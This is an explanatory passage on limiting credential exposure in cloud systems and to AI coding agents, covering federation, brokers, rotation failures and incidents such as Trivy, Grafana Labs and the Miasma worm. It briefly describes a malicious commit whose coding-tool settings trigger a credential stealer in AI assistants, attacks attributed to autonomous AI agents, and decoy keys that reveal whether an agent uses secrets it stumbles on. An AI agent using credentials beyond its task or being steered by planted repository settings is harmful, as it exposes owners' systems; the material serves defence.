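A build job that uploads software to a cloud platform has traditionally needed a static key. Workload identity federation lets the job sign in with a signed statement from the build system instead. An administrator first tells the cloud platform which build system to trust and which of its jobs may take on a certain role. Each run then works like this:

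1. The job requests an identity token from the build system.
2. The build system writes a short record of facts about the job, called claims, and signs it with a private key that never leaves the build system.
3. The job sends the signed token to the cloud platform.
4. The platform checks the signature with the build system's public key, and checks that the token comes from the right issuer, is meant for this platform and hasn't expired.
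5. The platform compares the remaining claims with the administrator's rule.
6. If they match, the platform issues a credential for the role, which usually expires within an hour or so.

For the backup program in the worked example, the claims might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "iss": "build-system.example.com",
  "aud": "cloud-platform.example.com",
  "sub": "repo:example-company/backup-tool:branch:main",
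  "exp": 1796000000
}
```

The four entries give the issuer, the intended recipient, the job's identity and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. Someone who reads the repository sees the role's name and the sign-in instructions, neither of which grants access.

Most of the security depends on the rule in step 5. GitHub uses the same issuer name for all customers of its public service, so a rule that checks only the issuer would accept a job from any stranger's repository. A rule that names the repository and branch keeps strangers out, but it still accepts that branch's job no matter what the job does.

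In June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Red Hat's npm packages in a campaign involving Miasma, a self-spreading program that steals developers' credentials. Cloudsmith's *The Miasma worm's path of destruction* describes how they took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and added build instructions that requested genuine identity tokens, which they used to publish the packages. The releases carried valid signed records of where they had been built, so ordinary scanners could not tell them from real updates.

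*A free GitHub account was all it took* (2026), from UT Austin's security centre RSOC, reports that researchers found more than 300 repositories at Microsoft, Google and Apache whose build pipelines anyone with a free account could hijack. Federation therefore protects a role from people who can read the repository, but not from people who can influence its jobs. It is still a large improvement in protection against read-only accounts.

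Programs that run inside a cloud platform have a simpler option that keeps keys out of their files and settings. On Azure, an administrator can attach a managed identity to a server or function, and a program there requests a short-lived token from an address that only software on that machine can reach. AWS and Google Cloud have equivalents. But the platform identifies only the machine, so any program on it can request the same token, including an agent with a command shell. The machine's permissions therefore have to be narrow. In the Storm-2949 attack, the script that tried to read the vault from a virtual machine failed because the machine's permissions were too narrow.

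Databases often still expect a username and password, but a secret store can create these on request. HashiCorp's Vault does this through an administrative account on the database. When a program requests access, Vault creates a new database user with limited permissions, gives the program the password, and deletes the user when the agreed time is up. A password that ends up in a log or an agent's transcript therefore soon stops working. The disadvantage is that Vault's administrative account must have permission to create users, and anyone who took over Vault could use that account.

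### Hiding the value from people who can read everything else

If a key has to exist, an administrator can still hide it from most readers. An auditor usually needs only to list secrets, not read their values, and a program needs only to read its own secrets by name. The administrator has to check what each "list" permission returns, because listing Lambda functions or Kubernetes Secrets also reveals the secret values stored in them.

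A service can also refuse to show a saved value to anyone. In the April 2026 Vercel breach, an attacker reached a system that held both ordinary environment variables and ones marked "sensitive". The attacker decrypted ordinary variables, but there was no evidence of access to the sensitive ones, according to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* (2026). This suggests that the protection worked but doesn't prove it. Vercel can decrypt sensitive values only while it builds a customer's application, according to its *Sensitive environment variables are now available*. However, someone who can change the build can make it print the value.

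Credential brokers apply the same idea to agents. An agent sends its request, without a key, to a broker that runs outside the agent's environment. The broker checks the request against its rules, adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the answer. Because the key never enters the model's context, the agent can't copy it into a transcript or reveal it to a stranger.

Claude Code on the web, which Anthropic released in October 2025, includes a broker for Git. The agent works in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and the user's GitHub token stays outside it. Git signs in to a proxy with a separate credential made for this purpose. The proxy checks the request, for example that it uploads only to the branch set for the task, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

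The agent can still read the whole repository, including any key in its history, and upload any code to its own branch. The proxy handles only Git. If a developer puts a database password in the environment so that the agent can run tests, the agent can read it.

The same month, the password manager 1Password announced Secure Agentic Autofill, a similar tool for agents that use a web browser. When the agent reaches a login page, a person approves the sign-in, and 1Password fills in the password through an encrypted connection without showing it to the model. Once signed in, the agent can do whatever the account allows on that site.

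A broker with a rule that allowed only changes to web domains would have saved PocketOS's database. Adding the key to every request would not have been enough, because the deletion request would have gone through too. Brokers are therefore most useful when a service's own keys are too broad, because the company can set limits that the service doesn't offer.

### Keys that work only in one place

Many services let an owner restrict a key to certain network addresses. A contractor who finds such a key in a repository and tries it from home gets an error. The restriction does not stop a reader inside the network, which is where companies tend to run their coding agents. It is also hard to maintain for programs whose addresses change often, so teams tend to widen the permitted range until it covers most of the company's network.

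A tighter restriction ties a credential to one running program. Kubernetes can issue a token that stops working when its program shuts down. A copy in last month's backup is useless if that program has since shut down, but a recent copy may still work.

A service can also tie a token to a private key, as the internet standard DPoP does for OAuth tokens. When the service issues a token, it includes a fingerprint of the program's public key. For each request, the program signs a short proof covering the address, the type of request and the time, and the service checks that the signature matches the fingerprint. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot sign a new proof without the private key.

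Binding a credential to a private key protects it only if the reader can't get the key too. If the program keeps both in the same folder, an account that can read the folder gets both. Some computers can store the private key in a chip that will sign with it but never release it. An agent running on that computer could still use the chip to sign, but it couldn't take the key elsewhere. The larger limitation is that many services accept only bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy.

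Narrowing a secret's scope helps in every case because it reduces P(s). Owners are often wrong about scope, as the firmware developer and PocketOS were, so they should test it by sending one harmless request that the key should not authorize. This test takes a minute, and it would have shown PocketOS that its token was not limited to web domains.

### Why owners don't replace their keys

Rotation is safe when the owner knows every place that uses the key. The owner usually creates a new key, moves each program to it, watches the logs until nothing uses the old one, and then revokes the old one. AWS allows two access keys per user so the old and new keys can work at the same time. It also lets the owner switch a key off before deleting it, and switch it back on if something breaks.

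Changing a secret is difficult when there are copies of it in several places. Suppose a company has used one database password since 2021, and it is now in a function's settings, a supplier's reporting tool and a script that runs once a quarter. If an engineer changes the password, the function fails at once and the engineer fixes it. The quarterly script fails two months later, when nobody remembers the change. After that, the engineer will probably put off the next rotation. Long-lived secrets make up 60% of the breaches of companies' own policies in GitGuardian's data, and duplicated secrets 16%, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*.

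Many companies rotate secrets on a fixed schedule, which does little against a thief who acts quickly. If a company replaces a key every 90 days and the key leaks at a random moment, it stays valid for another 45 days on average. The chance that the scheduled replacement happens within five minutes after the leak is about 1 in 26,000. Scheduled rotation still limits how long an old copy works and gives staff practice for an emergency. However, Help Net Security's article recommends replacing the schedule with rotation after events such as a new deployment, a change of permissions or suspicious activity.

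Short-lived credentials have a milder version of the same problem. A one-hour credential that leaks at a random moment has a 92% chance of being valid for at least five more minutes. Its expiry limits how long a thief can use it directly, but the thief can use it to create a new key that still works after it expires. After any leak, the owner therefore has to look for keys, accounts and permissions that the exposed identity created, as Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* advises.

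Automatic revocation disables an exposed key faster than any rotation schedule. When GitHub's scanner finds a key in a public repository, it can notify the company that issued it. Some issuers revoke the key immediately. AWS instead blocks some of the riskier actions and warns the owner, because revoking the key might suddenly stop a hospital's or a bank's systems. Outside scanners don't check private buckets or state files, so keys stored there don't get this protection.

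### Two incomplete rotations

Aqua Security makes Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known weaknesses. In late February 2026 an attacker stole a privileged token from Trivy's build system. ARMO (2026), a cloud-security company, attributes the theft to an autonomous AI agent. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but the replacement was "not fully comprehensive", according to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (Aqua Security, 2026). On 19 March the attacker used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious Trivy release and to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in build systems to code that stole secrets. That code looked for Terraform state files, among other things.

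Aqua contained the attack in about three hours. Three days later, the attacker returned, published more malicious versions, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) offers an explanation for the first failure. Aqua didn't revoke all the credentials at once, and during the few days the changeover took, the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets as Aqua created them. The safe order is to revoke every credential that can read the place where the new secrets will be stored before creating those secrets.

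Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, had a simpler problem, a stolen token that it failed to replace. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Says Code Breach Stemmed from TanStack Attack* reports that in May 2026 the company's build system automatically installed a malicious npm package that stole GitHub tokens. The company noticed on 11 May and quickly replaced many tokens, but Grafana Labs (2026) admits that it missed one because it had wrongly concluded that the build job using it was unaffected. The attackers used that token to copy the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom on 16 May, which the company refused to pay. It found no evidence that they had reached customers' systems.

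Grafana Labs froze its repositories and reopened each one only after reviewing it and moving it to a token broker, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. The broker, which isn't built for agents, issues short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens instead of hiding them. The next time a token leaks, the company will have far less to find and replace.

### The Microsoft repositories, June 2026

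On 19 May 2026 someone uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package for running long tasks on Azure, to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Kurmi (2026) writes in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that the attacker used a stolen publishing token and bypassed the project's build system. Microsoft confirmed the packages' removal less than two hours after the first upload.

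On 5 June someone used the same contributor's account to add a commit to the durabletask repository on GitHub. The commit message described a code change, but the commit contained only settings for coding tools and a program that steals credentials. A developer who opened the folder in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code could set off the program without running any of the project's own code. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. One contained a component that customers use to deploy software to Azure, so their build jobs began to fail.

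Researchers soon connected the two attacks. OpenSourceMalware, which published the list of disabled repositories, wrote in *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* that whoever held the credentials in May "plausibly never fully lost them". Cloudsmith wrote that Microsoft had probably never fully replaced the credentials. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) states this more definitely: "Someone forgot to change compromised credentials".

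Kurmi's analysis doesn't support that much certainty, because it gives three possible explanations for the account's reappearance. Microsoft may have left one of the contributor's tokens valid after May. The contributor may have had a new token stolen by opening an infected repository, which is how the worm spreads. Or the attacker may have used someone else's token and forged the author's name on the commit. Only the first would be a failure to replace credentials.

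Some of the 73 disabled repositories may have gone offline as a precaution. Kurmi documents a malicious commit in one repository, and HaystackID's *When the Worm Targets the Assistant* notes that nobody has publicly established whether the disabled repositories contained the credential-stealing program.

Microsoft has confirmed much less than the headlines suggest. In a support forum, a Microsoft representative blamed an "internal management issue". The company later told reporters that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content", and had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded material from them. It has since restored all the repositories but has not confirmed the theory of an incomplete clean-up, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*.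 Unreplaced credentials are still the simplest explanation, but Trivy and Grafana Labs are better evidence of the danger because both admitted what they had missed.

### How fast attackers and owners act

Attackers sometimes use a leaked key within minutes. When Unit 42 deliberately published AWS keys on GitHub in 2023, an attacker found and used them within about five minutes. Microsoft gave the same figure for an AI agent's attack in 2026. Attackers can also use stolen credentials weeks after the theft. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* reports that the Red Hat attack began with a session cookie, a small file that keeps a user signed in to a website, which had been on underground markets for seven weeks.

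| Case | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's published keys | From appearing on GitHub to an attacker's first use | About 5 minutes |
| CISA | From the researchers' warning until the last keys stopped working | About 48 hours |
| Grafana Labs | From noticing the theft to the ransom demand | 5 days |
| Websites that Demir and colleagues warned | From the warning until about a quarter of the keys stopped working | 2 weeks |
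| Trivy | From the incomplete rotation to the malicious release | 18 days |
| Red Hat | From the cookie reaching the market to the attack | 7 weeks |
| LiteLLM | From publication of the key to the break-in | 136 days |

These times start from different events, so they can't be averaged. They suggest that an owner who takes two days to revoke a key exposed on public GitHub will often be too late, because attackers search there constantly. But revocation on any of 136 days would have stopped the LiteLLM attack, so an old leak may not have caused damage yet.

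### Finding the key before someone else does

A commit-time scanner can stop a key before it reaches a shared repository. It runs on the developer's computer and checks each change before Git saves it, so the developer can remove any key it finds before the key enters the history. But each developer has to install the scanner, and they can skip the check.

Push protection moves the check to the hosting service, which rejects any upload that contains a recognisable key. The developer then has to rewrite the commits on their own computer, which is easy because nobody else has copied them yet. GitHub lets a developer override the block by giving a reason, such as that the key is only for testing. Push protection covers everyone who uploads to the repository, including agents. It mainly looks for known secret formats, because developers would soon override it out of habit if it blocked every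 string that looked like a password. As a result, it misses much of what other scanners miss.

Scanning the history of existing repositories finds older keys and is the quickest way to measure what a read-only account can reach. Grafana Labs says that after an earlier attack on its build system, it scanned all its repositories for credentials and made the scanner a compulsory step in its pipelines. According to its *Grafana security update*, the company also checked, by hand and with the scanner, that the stolen tokens no longer worked. This check is easy to omit, but it is the only direct evidence that a rotation is complete.

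Grafana Labs discovered that earlier attack because of a decoy key, also called a canary token. A decoy key looks real but gives access to nothing, and the service that issued it raises an alarm when anyone tries it. No program has a reason to use one, so an alarm usually means that someone is trying keys they found. According to Plushcap's *Grafana security update*, a summary of the company's post, the attacker copied a public repository, added malicious code to extract tokens, and triggered a decoy.

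A decoy raises an alarm only when someone tries to use it, so it misses an attacker who copies a whole repository but tries only the database password. The alarm may also come too late, because an attacker as fast as the one in Microsoft's case could be inside the vault before an engineer reads the alert. A company can improve its odds by placing several decoys and automatically suspending the account that could read them when an alarm goes off. Decoys can also test a company's own agents. If an agent with an ordinary task uses a decoy it finds in a settings file, this shows the administrator that the agent may use secrets it comes across, which they could not learn from reading its instructions.

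### Breaking the chain in the worked example

In the worked example, the review account got from one repository to the whole cloud account through the backup account's key, the bucket and the state file. The table shows what each change would do if the company made no others.

| What the reader relies on | Single change | What the review account can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| The backup account's key in an old commit | Revoke the key and give the backup program a managed identity | The repository |
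| The key works from any network | Restrict it to the backup program's network | The repository, unless the reader can get into that network |
| The state file is readable in the bucket | Encrypt the state before uploading it, with a key the backup account can't use, and remove old copies | The repository and the rest of the bucket |
| The state file contains the administrator's access key | Revoke it and use short-lived credentials | The repository, the bucket and the customer database |
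| The state file contains the database password | Replace it with passwords generated on request | The repository, the bucket and the whole cloud account |

The last change barely helps on its own, because an administrator's key can usually reset the database password or copy the database. Encrypting the state is attractive because the backup program can still copy the file without decrypting it.

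The company should revoke the backup account's key first, because that takes minutes and cuts off everyone who can read the repository. It should revoke the administrator's key next, because that key can do the most damage and revoking it protects the company from everyone who can read the bucket, including employees who could already read it without the old commit. If the two keys had been in use for years, probably nobody would know what depends on them, and the company would need to find out before switching them off.

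### Objections

All of these arrangements still depend on an initial proof of identity. A secret store needs a way to recognise its callers, and a person has to sign in to set up a managed identity. The Vercel attack started with a third-party AI tool's access to an employee's account, and no way of storing Vercel's customers' keys would have prevented that. Federation and managed identities replace a string in a file with the platform's own knowledge of which job or machine is making the request. For people, the best available proof is a sign-in key held in a hardware device, though the Red Hat case suggests that even this doesn't stop an attacker from using a session cookie stolen after sign-in. Some initial proof will always be needed, but one well-guarded login is much easier to watch than dozens of copied keys.

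Some services offer only static keys, so a company may have to use them. Help Net Security's article on the 29 million leaked secrets recommends keeping such a key in a secret store, giving each agent a different key, enforcing an expiry date and watching for leaks. Separate keys matter most in practice because, when one leaks, the owner knows which agent lost it and can revoke it without stopping the others. A broker can also hold the key to keep it away from the agent, although the key itself never expires.

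But a broker that holds many keys is itself worth attacking, as LiteLLM's internal tool for running agents was. Help Net Security's article describes a similar risk in platforms for building agents, whose access tokens can open a whole network of connected services. Heroku's database of customers' tokens is an example from outside AI. A broker is safer if it requests a short-lived credential for each task, as Grafana Labs' does, because it then holds fewer long-lived keys to steal. A company should also run separate brokers for test and production systems. With limits like these, a broker is still better than leaving the same keys in files that every agent can read.

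Tighter read roles can also interfere with work. If a monitoring tool fails because it can't list something, or an engineer can't diagnose a fault at night, an administrator may restore the broad role to stop the complaints, which exposes the secrets again. To make this less likely, administrators can build the role from logs of what the account actually read in the past few months, and let people request broader access for an hour or two, subject to a colleague's approval. Terraform users can give most readers a copy of the state with the sensitive values removed, if their tool offers one.

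Auditors are the hardest readers to restrict because their job includes checking for exposed secrets. A scanner with its own account can search for them instead and report only the file, line and type of each secret. The auditor can then tell the owner which secret to replace without seeing it. The scanner's account needs as much protection as an administrator's because it can read all the secrets the company has forgotten about.
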